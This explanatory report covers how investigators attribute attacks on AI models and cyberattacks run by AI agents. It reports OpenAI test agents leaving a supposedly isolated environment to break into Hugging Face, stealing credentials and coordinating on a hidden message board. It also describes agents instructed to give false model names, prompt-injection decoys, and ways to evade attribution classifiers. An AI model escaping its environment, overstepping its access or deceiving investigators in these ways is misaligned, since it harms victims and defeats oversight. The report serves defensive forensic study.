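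These habits are poor evidence of which model was attacking, because the researchers had told every agent to read the first settings and then write the largest possible values. They are better evidence of the attacker's objective, since a defender who had not seen the instructions could have inferred much of them from the habits.

The information about software is less certain than the record of commands. The forms contained nine different descriptions of the client software, some with specific version numbers. If all the agents ran on the same software, at least some of these descriptions were guesses.

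Dell'Omo and Voltani recovered no real identity. When filling in the name of their organisation, the agents made up names such as "ABC Corporation". An agent could give the real name only if it knew who was running it, and an attacker has no reason to include that in the agent's instructions.

In an earlier test with 360 agents, the researchers compared direct questions with requests that looked like part of operating the equipment. Direct questions obtained no genuine information from three of the four groups, while the operational requests obtained answers from every group, at rates between 48% and 98%. This fits the finding in *Say Shibboleth* that agents name themselves more readily when a service requires it than when prompted by a hidden message. The agents in this test also all used one model, so other models may be more cautious.

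### An attacker who exposed their own files

In one of the clearest cases of 2026, investigators identified the model and harness without fingerprinting. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacking campaign that used the Chinese language model DeepSeek through the harness Hermes Agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates the team's report to 30 July.

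The attacker controlled the agent through the messaging service Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which put the whole directory on the internet. Unit 42 found target lists, attack scripts, access keys, configuration files and logs of the agent's sessions. The logs and configuration files showed that DeepSeek had chosen the targets and that Hermes Agent had run the commands.

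The evidence was weaker for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attacker had also installed it and given it full access to folders used for developing attacks. But the attacker had limited the storage of its responses, and Unit 42 recovered no conversations. The team therefore reports signs that the attacker used Codex, but says it can't verify this.

The files also showed that the autonomous agent caused little of the damage. DeepSeek looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded public attack code and tried it on several targets, but those attempts failed. The attacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Identifying DeepSeek as the model used in the campaign would not have explained how those victims were attacked.

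Unit 42 also described the attacker, giving two aliases, knaithe and KnYuan, and a location, Zhuhai, China. As evidence, it cited the attacker's activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they maintained a tool that collects reports of new vulnerabilities. This attribution is based on the person's online accounts. The choice of DeepSeek adds little evidence, because anyone can use the model.

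Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case with much weaker evidence about the model. During negotiations, the attacker said they had used frontier AI models. An attacker demanding money may want to seem more capable than they are, so this claim needs support from logs or other records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. It took another four days to establish whose agents they were.

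Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its later technical account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside service for running code, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. Such a reconstruction can explain an intrusion step by step without revealing who was operating the agents.

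OpenAI did not at first suspect its own agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an internal monitoring tool flagged unusual activity.

OpenAI says in its technical report that it found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and contacted the company on 20 July to have them replaced. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

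The credentials alone were not conclusive, because one of OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other attackers could have found them too. On 20 July, OpenAI initially concluded that its agents' activity was "likely related" to the intrusion. It could then check this against internal records of the agents' actions and messages, which no outside investigator had.

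Those records also identified the models. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders building a style classifier would have had no examples from the unreleased model. At best, their classifier might have mistaken the agents' writing for another OpenAI model's, which would still have suggested the right company.

Identifying OpenAI as the operator did not mean that anyone there had ordered the attack. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and it says the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. The agents stole credentials and downloaded private code, so a defender could easily have mistaken the attack for spying or ordinary crime.

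OpenAI has an interest in showing that the attack was unintended, so outside checks matter. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, conducted their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on a hidden message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Investigators who counted each agent as a separate attacker would have greatly overestimated the number of organisations involved.

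### What a model's name is worth

Two attacks using the same model is weak evidence that they came from the same attacker, because many attackers may use that model. As with attack methods, a match is stronger evidence if the combination of model and harness is rare.

The attacker's own instructions may be more distinctive. White and colleagues trained a system to judge whether two conversations came from agents with the same model and the same hidden instructions. They report that, for instructions it had not seen in training, the system scored a randomly chosen matching pair above a randomly chosen non-matching one 77% of the time with one conversation from each agent, and 94% of the time with 50 (AUCs of 0.77 and 0.94).

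In another test, on conversations with suspected scammers, the system had an AUC of 0.87. That test counted two conversations as matching only if they came from the same account, so conversations from two accounts run by one gang would have counted as different. People can also copy or sell instructions, so matching instructions don't prove the same person was responsible.

Identifying the model is most useful when investigators can use it to work out which company to ask for records. A provider that runs the model on its own servers may know which account used it, how the customer paid and what the agent wrote. Investigators can give the provider the time of the attack and the exact text the agent left on the attacked systems. If the provider has kept the model's outputs, it could search them for that text and find the account. A match of the exact text is much stronger evidence than a match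 in style.

The DeepSeek campaign shows how much a provider's records of an attacker depend on the attacker's route to the model. The attacker connected to DeepSeek directly, so DeepSeek may have records of the account. The attacker reached Codex and Claude Code through a third-party proxy, so the account those providers saw may have been the proxy's. Even so, OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account after repeated requests that broke its rules, and that it believes the account was linked to the campaign. Limiting what Codex stored on the attacker's machine did not affect OpenAI's own safety logs.

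An account can also be stolen or shared, so the provider's records may lead to another victim. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, as anyone can with the Llama model in *Stinging the Swarm*, no provider has a record of the attack.

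## What more does it take to name a person, group or state?

After tracing an attack to a method, a model or an account, investigators still have to find out who was behind it. They rely mainly on evidence from outside the altered input, sometimes including informants' reports or intercepted messages.

Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution, distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who used it and to the party ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on what the victim wants to do. An operator only needs to identify a machine to block it, but the police need to identify a person, and a government considering sanctions needs to know who gave the orders.

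### From technical traces to an actor

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers in their 2015 Q Model. At the tactical layer, analysts work out how the attack happened. At the operational layer, they work out the kind of operation and the attacker's profile. At the strategic layer, they ask who was responsible and why.

For an adversarial example, tactical questions include whether the attacker used PGD and which account sent the image. An operational question is whether ten similar images belong to one campaign. A strategic question is whether a competitor, a criminal gang or a government wanted the model to fail. Attribution can start at any layer, since an intelligence tip may arrive before anyone notices a strange input.

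Conclusions usually become less certain towards the strategic layer. Analysts can often tell from files and logs how an intruder got in, but to explain the motive they have to form hypotheses and test them against other evidence. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources an investigation can draw on its "aperture", and argue that a wide aperture matters most for strategic questions.

Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions that came to light in 1998. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. These other sources allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

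One person's carelessness sometimes connects an attack to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Photographs in an online album then led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agree, but they report that other security companies are more sceptical of research into online identities. Unit 42 used similar evidence in the DeepSeek case, but the aliases and location it published do not link the attacker to an organisation.

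### Where an adversarial input fits

In 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page describes it as a set of best practices and a simple scheme for describing attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. An attack on a machine-learning model can supply evidence for each of the guide's five kinds of indicator.

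| Indicator | In an ordinary intrusion | In an attack with an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Tradecraft | How the intruder gets in and moves around | Attack method, settings, source model and pattern of queries |
| Infrastructure | Servers and domain names | Accounts, addresses and servers that sent the queries and the input |
| Malware | Programs left on the victim's computers | The attack code, if investigators can get it |
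| Intent | What the intruder stole or damaged | The system attacked and the wrong answer it gave |
| Outside sources | Reports from companies, researchers and governments | The same reports, and a seller's record of who received which copy |

Dotter and colleagues connect adversarial inputs to both tradecraft and malware. The connection with tradecraft is closer, because intruders often load their software onto the victim's network, where analysts can take it apart, whereas an attacker who computes a perturbation can keep the code and send only its output.

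This also makes the evidence easier to fake. Someone using a public attack library can switch from PGD to DeepFool by changing a line of code. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) considers malware and its code reliable evidence because attackers find it hard to disguise them without weakening their operations. That argument is reasonable for a program that took months to write, but it doesn't apply to an attack taken from a public library.

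Infrastructure is often more useful because attackers tend to reuse it. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) recounts that, after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, analysts found malware, domain names and IP addresses that matched earlier North Korean campaigns. They attributed the attack to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Investigators may find a customer record for a rented server, but a hijacked server may lead them to another victim.

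The guide also has analysts state their confidence as high, moderate or low. Sophos, a security company, defines these levels for its own reports. High confidence requires consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps and assumptions, little potential for deception, and a serious look at alternatives. Even then, the judgement may be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for a higher rating. By these definitions, a perturbation alone could not support high confidence about an actor, since it is a single source and the attacker controls it completely.

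### When a match adds nothing

Suppose investigators suspect two groups, X and Y, and a classifier says that the attacker used PGD. Both groups use PGD from the same public library in 60% of their attacks. The classifier recognises PGD 90% of the time, and gives the same answer for 5% of attacks that used another method. If X was responsible, the probability of this answer is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

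The calculation for Y is the same, so the likelihood ratio between them is 0.56/0.56 = 1. If the investigators thought X was 70% likely to be responsible before they ran the classifier, they should still think so afterwards. A perfect classifier wouldn't help, because the ratio would then be 0.60/0.60. The match does count against a third group that never uses PGD.

Now suppose the perturbation matches a private tool that investigators have seen in X's earlier attacks. X uses it in 30% of its attacks. Y has no known copy but might have stolen one, so the investigators put Y's rate at 0.1%.

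| Evidence | Probability if X did it | Probability if Y did it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, which both groups use equally often | 56% | 56% | 1 |
| PGD, which Y uses half as often as X | 56% | 30.5% | 1.8 |
| Private tool, with 5% false matches | 30.5% | 5.1% | 6 |
| Private tool, with 1% false matches | 27.7% | 1.1% | 25 |
| Private tool, with no false matches | 27% | 0.09% | 300 |

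The private tool is much better evidence only if the classifier rarely mistakes something else for it. With 5% false matches, almost every "match" from Y would be an error, and the ratio would fall from 300 to 6.

Rid and Buchanan describe the same contrast in ordinary malware. Some modules are so common that they hardly help identify anyone. But Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with the spying program Duqu. Very few people could have had that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both programs. Even a rare tool can have several users, though. The security company FireEye has described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same software to several hacking groups. If X and Y shared a supplier, the ratio for a private tool could fall back towards 1.

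Rid and Buchanan would distrust these figures, because they argue that no technical routine can calculate attribution and that formal models can give a false impression of precision. The percentages here are guesses, and Apruzzese and colleagues could not find a confirmed real attack from which to estimate them. But even without exact figures, an analyst can see that a tool used equally by both suspects cannot distinguish them.

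### Olympic Destroyer and planted evidence

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Some programs contain a block of data that records which tools built them. The block in Olympic Destroyer matched malware from Lazarus, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea. Kaspersky then found that the block did not fit the rest of the program and concluded that someone had forged it.

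This was a false flag. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* attributes the attack to Sandworm, a group within Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, and says that mistakes such as reusing infrastructure identified the attackers. The attackers could copy a few bytes from Lazarus without affecting how their malware worked. Replacing all their servers and domain names would have taken more effort, so they reused some of them.

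The possibility of forgery weakens a clue even when nobody has forged it. Suppose a clue appears in 60% of one group's attacks and never appears by accident in anyone else's. The clue would be conclusive if forgery were impossible, but if the other suspects would plant a copy in 10% of their attacks, the likelihood ratio is only 0.60/0.10 = 6. Rid and Buchanan consider language settings and working hours easy to fake, though investigators still use both.

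*A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (2024) argues that political context can help expose a false flag. North Korea was sending athletes to the Pyeongchang Games, while Russia had been barred from competing under its own flag after a doping scandal. That made Russia a plausible suspect in the attack on the Games, but motive alone is weak evidence, and a forger can choose to frame a country that has one.

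A false flag may also help the attacker after experts have seen through it. The Cipher Brief suggests that attackers may want to make the public doubt the attribution, so that a government has less support for responding. They are not necessarily trying to fool intelligence services, which have sources beyond the technical traces.

### Anthropic's case against GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to the Washington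 Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

As the model's provider, Anthropic could examine what the attackers asked Claude to do and which accounts they used. This is good evidence of the tool used and the operation's immediate aims. To show that a state sponsored the operation, Anthropic would also need evidence linking the people behind the accounts to a government.

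The public has seen little of that evidence. Anthropic said it spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, but it did not publish the registration, payment or login details that might show who held the accounts. Outside security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses or file hashes, and did not explain the attribution to China. Other defenders therefore could not use the report to check the claim or search their own networks for the same attackers.

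Anthropic presented the attribution as a judgement in its announcement, where it assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but as a fact in the opening of its full report. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* entry is more careful than either, and refers to a "purported" state-linked group.

Investigators can have good reasons to withhold evidence. Publishing it may show attackers how they were caught, and account records may identify innocent people. Rid and Buchanan accept that disclosure can harm sources and methods, but they argue that details make an accusation more credible, let outsiders improve the analysis and help other organisations defend themselves. A company can let an independent team examine evidence that it won't publish, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

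Anthropic may well have been right to attribute GTG-1002 to a state, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on this. Its claim that someone misused Claude Code to hack is easier to accept because Anthropic could observe the misuse directly.

### Linking many campaigns

If one attack contains too little evidence to name an actor, investigators might combine evidence from many attacks. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. In the simulation, defenders hide tracking code, called a beacon, in documents, passwords or source code. When an attacker opens one of these, the beacon sends back details such as an IP address, a time zone and the attacker's tools.

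Weinberg created eight imaginary actors, modelled on published descriptions of state-backed groups, and gave each 12 campaigns. He reduced each campaign to a fingerprint of 24 numbers. To compare a new campaign with an actor's earlier ones, ARCANE computes

score = the average of S(f, fₖ) × e^(−δdₖ)

Here f is the new fingerprint, fₖ is an earlier one and S is their similarity, from 0 to 1. dₖ is the number of days since the earlier campaign, and δ controls how quickly old evidence loses weight. The average leaves out earlier campaigns that are not similar enough.

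ARCANE named the right actor 30.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A simpler method, which compared each campaign with an average profile of each actor, was right 43.2% of the time. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), but ARCANE showed no improvement over the simpler one.

Weinberg's explanation is that skilled groups behave alike. They hide behind the same anonymity networks, change tools often and disguise their location. Pairs of campaigns by the same actor had an average similarity of 0.848, compared with 0.802 for pairs by different actors. The average fingerprints of two simulated Chinese groups that shared tools had a similarity of 0.99.

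ARCANE's design may also be to blame, because its formula for turning scores into probabilities limits how much a match can count. Even a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 (0.95/0.436), so the method would report low confidence however distinctive the actors were. The published algorithm also starts each campaign with the previous campaign's final probabilities, even though a different actor may be responsible.

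The simpler method also used past campaigns to build its profiles, so the comparison doesn't show that linking campaigns is useless. The results for both methods depend on the behaviour Weinberg chose to simulate.

Weinberg found that accuracy stayed between 20.6% and 25.2% however hard the simulated actors tried to avoid identification. He concludes that defenders can use beacons without worrying that attackers will react. That conclusion is too strong, because accuracy was so low to begin with that evasion could do little to reduce it.

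The test also used a closed set of eight known actors, so it could not show what happens when a new group appears. Weinberg suggests adding information about victims, working patterns and connections between servers, which would bring the method closer to what human analysts do.

### How sure does an investigator need to be?

The certainty an investigator needs depends on what happens if they are wrong. The earlier threshold for public accusations, C/(B + C), also applies to other decisions, where B is the benefit of being right and C is the harm of a mistake. The harm values in this table are illustrative.

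| Action | What the investigator has to establish | Harm of a mistake, compared with the benefit | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a defence | The attack method or route | One tenth | 9% |
| Warn other defenders | Technical signs of the attack | Half | 33% |
| Suspend an account | That the account took part | Equal | 50% |
| Accuse someone in public | The actor | Nine times | 90% |

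An investigator could be 95% sure that an account sent an attack, which is ample reason to suspend the account, but only 20% sure who controlled it.

A defence such as limiting queries does little harm if the investigator has misidentified the attack method, so the team can act on weak evidence. Suspending an account requires stronger evidence because it may cut off an innocent customer, including one whose account someone else has stolen. A temporary suspension with a quick way to appeal does less harm, so it requires less certainty.

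Defenders can warn others about an attack without naming a culprit. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the company's analysts first group related activity under a temporary name, and only later connect it to a named group of intruders. Other organisations can then search for the same servers and techniques without accepting a theory about who is behind them.

Publishing technical details can disrupt an attacker even without an accusation. Kaspersky's 2013 reports on two spying campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, did not identify a suspect or even a country, yet the intruders retreated, according to Rid and Buchanan. The operators of another campaign, Careto, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. These cases suggest that attribution can be useful even when investigators cannot name anyone, though some of the attackers may only have moved to new servers.

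Public accusations need much stronger evidence. ORF America (2023) treats high-confidence attribution as a precondition for holding attackers accountable, but notes that states often choose not to name the culprit. When states do make accusations, the public can't always judge how strong the evidence is. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some of these accusations mention evidence and few state a level of confidence.

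In the United States, a grand jury can indict someone on probable cause, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors may also have to prove more than who carried out the attack. Eichensehr (2020) points out that a US charge of economic espionage covers only someone who intends or knows that stealing a trade secret will benefit a foreign government, and an altered image could hardly prove that intent or knowledge.

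An indictment can also serve as a public accusation, a practice that Keitner examines in *Attribution by Indictment* (2019). In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American organisations. Rid and Buchanan note that the indictment described the thefts in unusual detail but gave few forensic details to support the attribution. If the defendants never come to trial, no court will test that evidence.

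### Wording a finding

A report should state a separate conclusion for each level of attribution, with the alternatives and the confidence in each. Otherwise readers may assume that strong evidence for the method is also strong evidence for the actor. Here is an example for an invented case:

> The attacker probably used PGD (moderate confidence), though a modified version is also possible. In tests that included unfamiliar methods, the classifier gave this answer 20 times as often for PGD as for other methods. The account that sent the image used a server that also sent attacks in March and April. One operator probably carried out all three attacks (moderate confidence), but the hosting company may have rented the server to several customers. According to two independent reports, group X used this server last year. X may be responsible (low confidence), but so may a later customer or someone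 imitating X. We gave the use of PGD no weight in this judgement because it is available to anyone. The hosting company's customer records could change our view.

If those records showed that X gave up the server in January, the investigators would have to withdraw their suspicion of X, but they would have no reason to change their finding about PGD or remove a defence based on it.

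## Could attribution tools help attackers avoid identification?

Most attribution experiments involve attackers who don't try to hide. If a reliable attribution tool became public, attackers could use it too. They could learn which traces give them away, check an attack before sending it, and try to make it look like someone else's work. Publishing the tool could therefore make it less reliable, especially against careful attackers.

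How much an attribution tool helps attackers depends on what they could do without it. Someone who uses a public attack library gains little, because they can already switch methods. The tool is more useful to an attacker with distinctive habits, who may not know which of those habits investigators can recognise.

Published error rates also become harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier recognises a private attack method 90% of the time. If the attacker has the same classifier and discards every version of the attack it recognises, investigators receive only the versions it misses. The 90% figure still holds for attackers without the classifier, but investigators can't tell whether this attacker had it.

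People who build detectors for deepfakes, images or recordings made or altered with AI, have the same problem. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe a trade-off in which making a detector more accessible also makes it easier to get around. They consulted ten specialists from the media, technology companies and human rights work, and concluded that no single way of handling this trade-off is best.

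Investigators can re-examine a stored attack years later with a tool that didn't exist when the attacker sent it, whereas a screening platform checks images as they arrive.

### How disguise misleads investigators

A disguised attack may leave investigators with no attribution or a wrong one. If the attribution is wrong, they may blame an innocent person, company or state, as when early analyses of Olympic Destroyer pointed to North Korea.

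A wrong attribution is the worst of these for an operator choosing a defence. An operator who knows that the method hasn't been identified can fall back on general protections, such as limiting queries, but one who trusts a wrong answer may prepare for a method that the attacker isn't using. Wrong attributions also do the most damage when investigators link incidents, because they can make two attackers' incidents look like one campaign.

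When an attribution could lead to a suspended account, a public accusation or a prosecution, blaming an innocent party is much worse than naming nobody. The real attacker escapes either way, but a false accusation also punishes someone else. Frequent failures to name anyone may weaken deterrence more than false accusations do, however, because attackers who rarely see anyone identified have little to fear.

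The tool's design affects which outcome is more likely. If the tool has no "unknown" option, an attacker who hides successfully will always cause a wrong attribution.

### Tests of attackers who hide

In 2021, Dotter and colleagues at MITRE warned that identifying the source model may be impossible if an attacker obtains the attribution classifier and designs attacks to defeat it. They did not test this. They suggested that identifying the attack method would be more robust, but said this needed further study.

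That is plausible when an attacker combines several source models, as in the earlier example with two linear models, where the method stayed recognisable. It is less plausible when the attacker has the classifier, because they could also study how it identifies methods.

Pasquini and colleagues did test attackers who hide their identity, using AI agents built on six models. They sent the agents to the decoy change desk, which asks each agent to name its model and explain the changes it wants. They told the agents never to reveal their model and to claim instead to be one of three other real models, from Google, ByteDance and Meta, none of which was among the candidates.

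| Evidence | Right model, no instruction to hide | Right model, told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |

The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The system normally accepts a valid name and uses writing style only when there isn't one, so its combined accuracy also fell to 8%. In nearly all the other runs, it would have named a model not involved in the attack. A defender who relied on that result might have asked the wrong company for its records.

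Pasquini and colleagues then changed the rule so that the system accepts a declared name only if it has writing samples from that model, and otherwise uses style. This raised accuracy to 79%, because the system was right in the 8% of runs in which agents gave their own name and in 77% of the remaining 92%. Accuracy did not change for agents that had not been told to hide.

Under the new rule, the traps would have ignored the declared name that identified DeepSeek-V4.1 in the internet trial, because the researchers had no samples of that model's writing. The rule worked here because all the false names were outside the list of candidates, and it gives no protection against a false name on the list. A safer approach is to treat the declared name as a claim, compare it with the writing and report any disagreement.

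The result for writing style is encouraging, but the agents had instructions only to hide their names and none to change how they wrote. The test shows that a model told to lie about its name still writes much as before, but it did not cover attackers who also disguise the writing.

It also covered only six models, one trap and one task, gaining access to the target. With so few models, the difference between 81% and 77% could be chance. Both figures are well above the average of about 53% that the style classifier achieved on the same six models in the main experiment. Using a single task may have made the writing easier to compare, so defenders shouldn't expect 77% in other cases.

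### When people disguise their writing

Research on human authors gives a better idea of what happens when someone disguises their style. Stylometry identifies authors from measurable habits in their writing. In the best-known experiment on disguise, volunteers wrote one short essay in a style different from their own and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy.

*A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that, with 40 candidate authors, the precision of attribution fell from over 80% to under 10% when passages in which people hid their writing style were included.

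However, part of that fall came from differences in subject matter rather than disguise. The original researchers compared the disguised essays, which were all on set subjects, with samples of the volunteers' ordinary work. People often return to the same subjects in their ordinary work, which gives a classifier extra clues. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) corrected this by adding a control group that wrote on the same subject as the others without instructions to change their style.

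With ten candidates, the classifier named the right author for about 40% of the ordinary essays and 20% of the disguised ones, compared with 10% for random guessing. The comparison was much fairer, although the groups had only 17 to 27 writers each.

Disguise therefore halved the classifier's accuracy without removing all the evidence. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine candidates, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.067 = 6 for an ordinary essay and 0.20/0.089 = 2.25 for a disguised one. An investigator who always accuses the top candidate would miss the real writer and accuse an innocent person 80% of the time instead of 60%.

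Tests of disguised attacks on machine-learning models need a control group for the same reason. Compression or an unfamiliar image collection could also explain a fall in accuracy.

Imitation can also direct suspicion at a chosen person. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a review of this research, reports that people who imitated another writer in the early experiments got classifiers to attribute their text to that writer.

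Skill seems to affect how well a writer can imitate someone else's style and fool a classifier. *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt, 2012) tested winning entries from contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. A classifier trained only on Hemingway, Faulkner and Cormac McCarthy attributed 84% of the Hemingway imitations and 67% of the Faulkner imitations to the intended author. Volunteers imitating McCarthy succeeded only 47% of the time.

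But the people who wrote the imitations were not among the three possible answers, so the test shows only which novelist each imitation most resembled. A classifier that also had samples of the real writer's work might not have chosen the novelist.

### What disguise costs the attacker

Trying to avoid identification may make an attack less effective, require more effort or leave new traces. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks for human writing, but they are still largely assumptions for adversarial perturbations.

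Afroz and colleagues report that volunteers spent an average of 30 minutes to an hour writing texts of about 500 words in a style other than their own. The agents that gave false names needed only a few sentences of instructions to hide. The effort a person needs to disguise themselves is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed by someone who uses an agent.

Disguise can also leave traces of its own. Afroz and colleagues trained a classifier to separate ordinary writing, imitation and other disguised writing. Its overall F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6%, though most of the texts were ordinary writing, the easiest kind to classify. It found 83% of the imitations and 86% of the other disguised texts.

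A classifier trained on the volunteers' texts identified only 57% of the contest entries as imitations. The contest winners were better writers than the volunteers, chose their own subjects and imitated different novelists. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* considers deceptive writing more generally and concludes that no stylistic trace of deception holds across subjects. Investigators therefore cannot rely on a detector of disguised writing to work on people or subjects unlike those in its training data.

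The same study also examined a long-running hoax in which Thomas MacMaster, an American man, wrote a blog called "A Gay Girl in Damascus" while posing as a Syrian woman, Amina Arraf. The disguise detector flagged only 14% of the posts, which was below its error rate. By then MacMaster had spent years writing as Amina in an online discussion group, where ordinary authorship attribution did not link any of her posts to him.

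On the blog, however, ordinary attribution assigned 54% of the posts to MacMaster. Afroz and colleagues conclude that it is hard to keep up a second style for a long time. The same may be true of an attacker who runs many campaigns, since a single lapse could connect them. But the classifier had very few candidates, and it assigned ten posts to MacMaster's wife, whom people had also suspected before he confessed. Investigators who relied on one of those ten posts would have been misled, even though the classifier found the right author overall.

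An attacker who uses adversarial examples and wants to avoid identification has to fool the target model without leaving a recognisable signature. This leaves fewer perturbations to choose from, and the best of them may do less damage than the best one overall, or just as much. Researchers would have to measure how often disguised attacks still succeed, how much extra computation they need and whether they have a new signature.

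The attacker might gain a good deal in return. Gong and colleagues built a network to reconstruct perturbations, and it became much less reliable, though not useless, when the attacker planned for it. However, that test measured reconstruction, not identification of the attack method or source model.

### The case for publishing

A defender who relies on a secret tool may not discover its weaknesses until an attacker does. Because other people had published their defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* could show that seven of them failed. Attribution classifiers need the same scrutiny, particularly because many have been tested only on attacks like those in their training data.

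Publication also allows independent researchers to repeat an experiment. The researchers who replicated the stylometry study found that it lacked a control group and measured how much difference this made. They could reuse the original texts and instructions because both were available. They had to leave out a third way of disguising text, which the original study had tried on a different collection, because they could not recover the texts or the details of the method.

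The argument for openness is strongest when someone may be punished. An accused person needs to know how often the tool is wrong and whether its testers included methods and suspects like those in the case. As the earlier example with 13 attack methods showed, the value of a match depends heavily on what investigators assume about unlisted methods, and the accused can't contest that assumption unless the investigators disclose it.

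### The case for restricting access

Leibowicz and colleagues accept that a detector works better when the people it is meant to catch don't know about it. They note that fraud prevention has often depended on a period of secrecy. They also warn that well-meaning researchers who publish methods for evading a detector may make those methods available to many more attackers.

Decoys are especially vulnerable. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because each use makes the technique better known and less effective. In a test they cite, an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt contained clues for recognising them, and 19% of the time without the clues.

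A decoy can lose its value after a single attack, even if its designer never publishes anything about it. In Pasquini and colleagues' prompt-injection test, the agents reported the injections to their operators, and one suggested warning other agents about the server. However, no agent treated the trap's own request for a name as hostile during the attack.

### Publishing part of a tool

Publishing a method but withholding the trained classifier would probably slow attackers down rather than stop them. If the training data came from public attack libraries, an attacker could build a similar classifier and practise evading it. Withholding reference data from real incidents would give more protection, because outsiders can't recreate that data, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking the results.

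Another possibility is to publish everything except a secret key. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, do this for a system that identifies which generator made a synthetic image:

1. For each generator, the investigator uses the key to choose a set of pixel positions.
2. The investigator trains a network on images from that generator to predict the values of those pixels. Because the network learns that generator's regularities, it makes larger errors on images from other generators.
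3. To attribute a new image, the investigator runs all the networks on it and picks the generator whose network makes the smallest error.

An attacker who knows the method but not the key can train similar networks, but those networks will predict different pixels. This makes them a much worse guide to the real system than a copy of an ordinary classifier is to the original.

The system identified the right generator 99.17% of the time among 12 face-image generators, and 98.83% of the time among six closely related versions of one generator. Yao and Juarez also tested whether attackers could make it name any wrong generator (removal) or one they had chosen (forgery). Both kinds of attack succeeded about 1% of the time or less. Measuring them separately is useful because forgery could let an attacker choose which innocent party gets blamed.

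These results apply only while the key stays secret and the attacker can't submit images to the system and see its answers. A public website that attributed any image a visitor uploaded would break the second condition. The protection also weakened sharply once the attacker knew a substantial share of the hidden pixels. The tests used generated faces, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on adversarial perturbations, which are usually much fainter.

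A team could also give the complete tool only to vetted defenders. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that restricting access is easier when experts use a detector on a few important cases than when a platform runs it billions of times. Forensic attribution is usually more like the expert use, so a small group could keep control of the tool.

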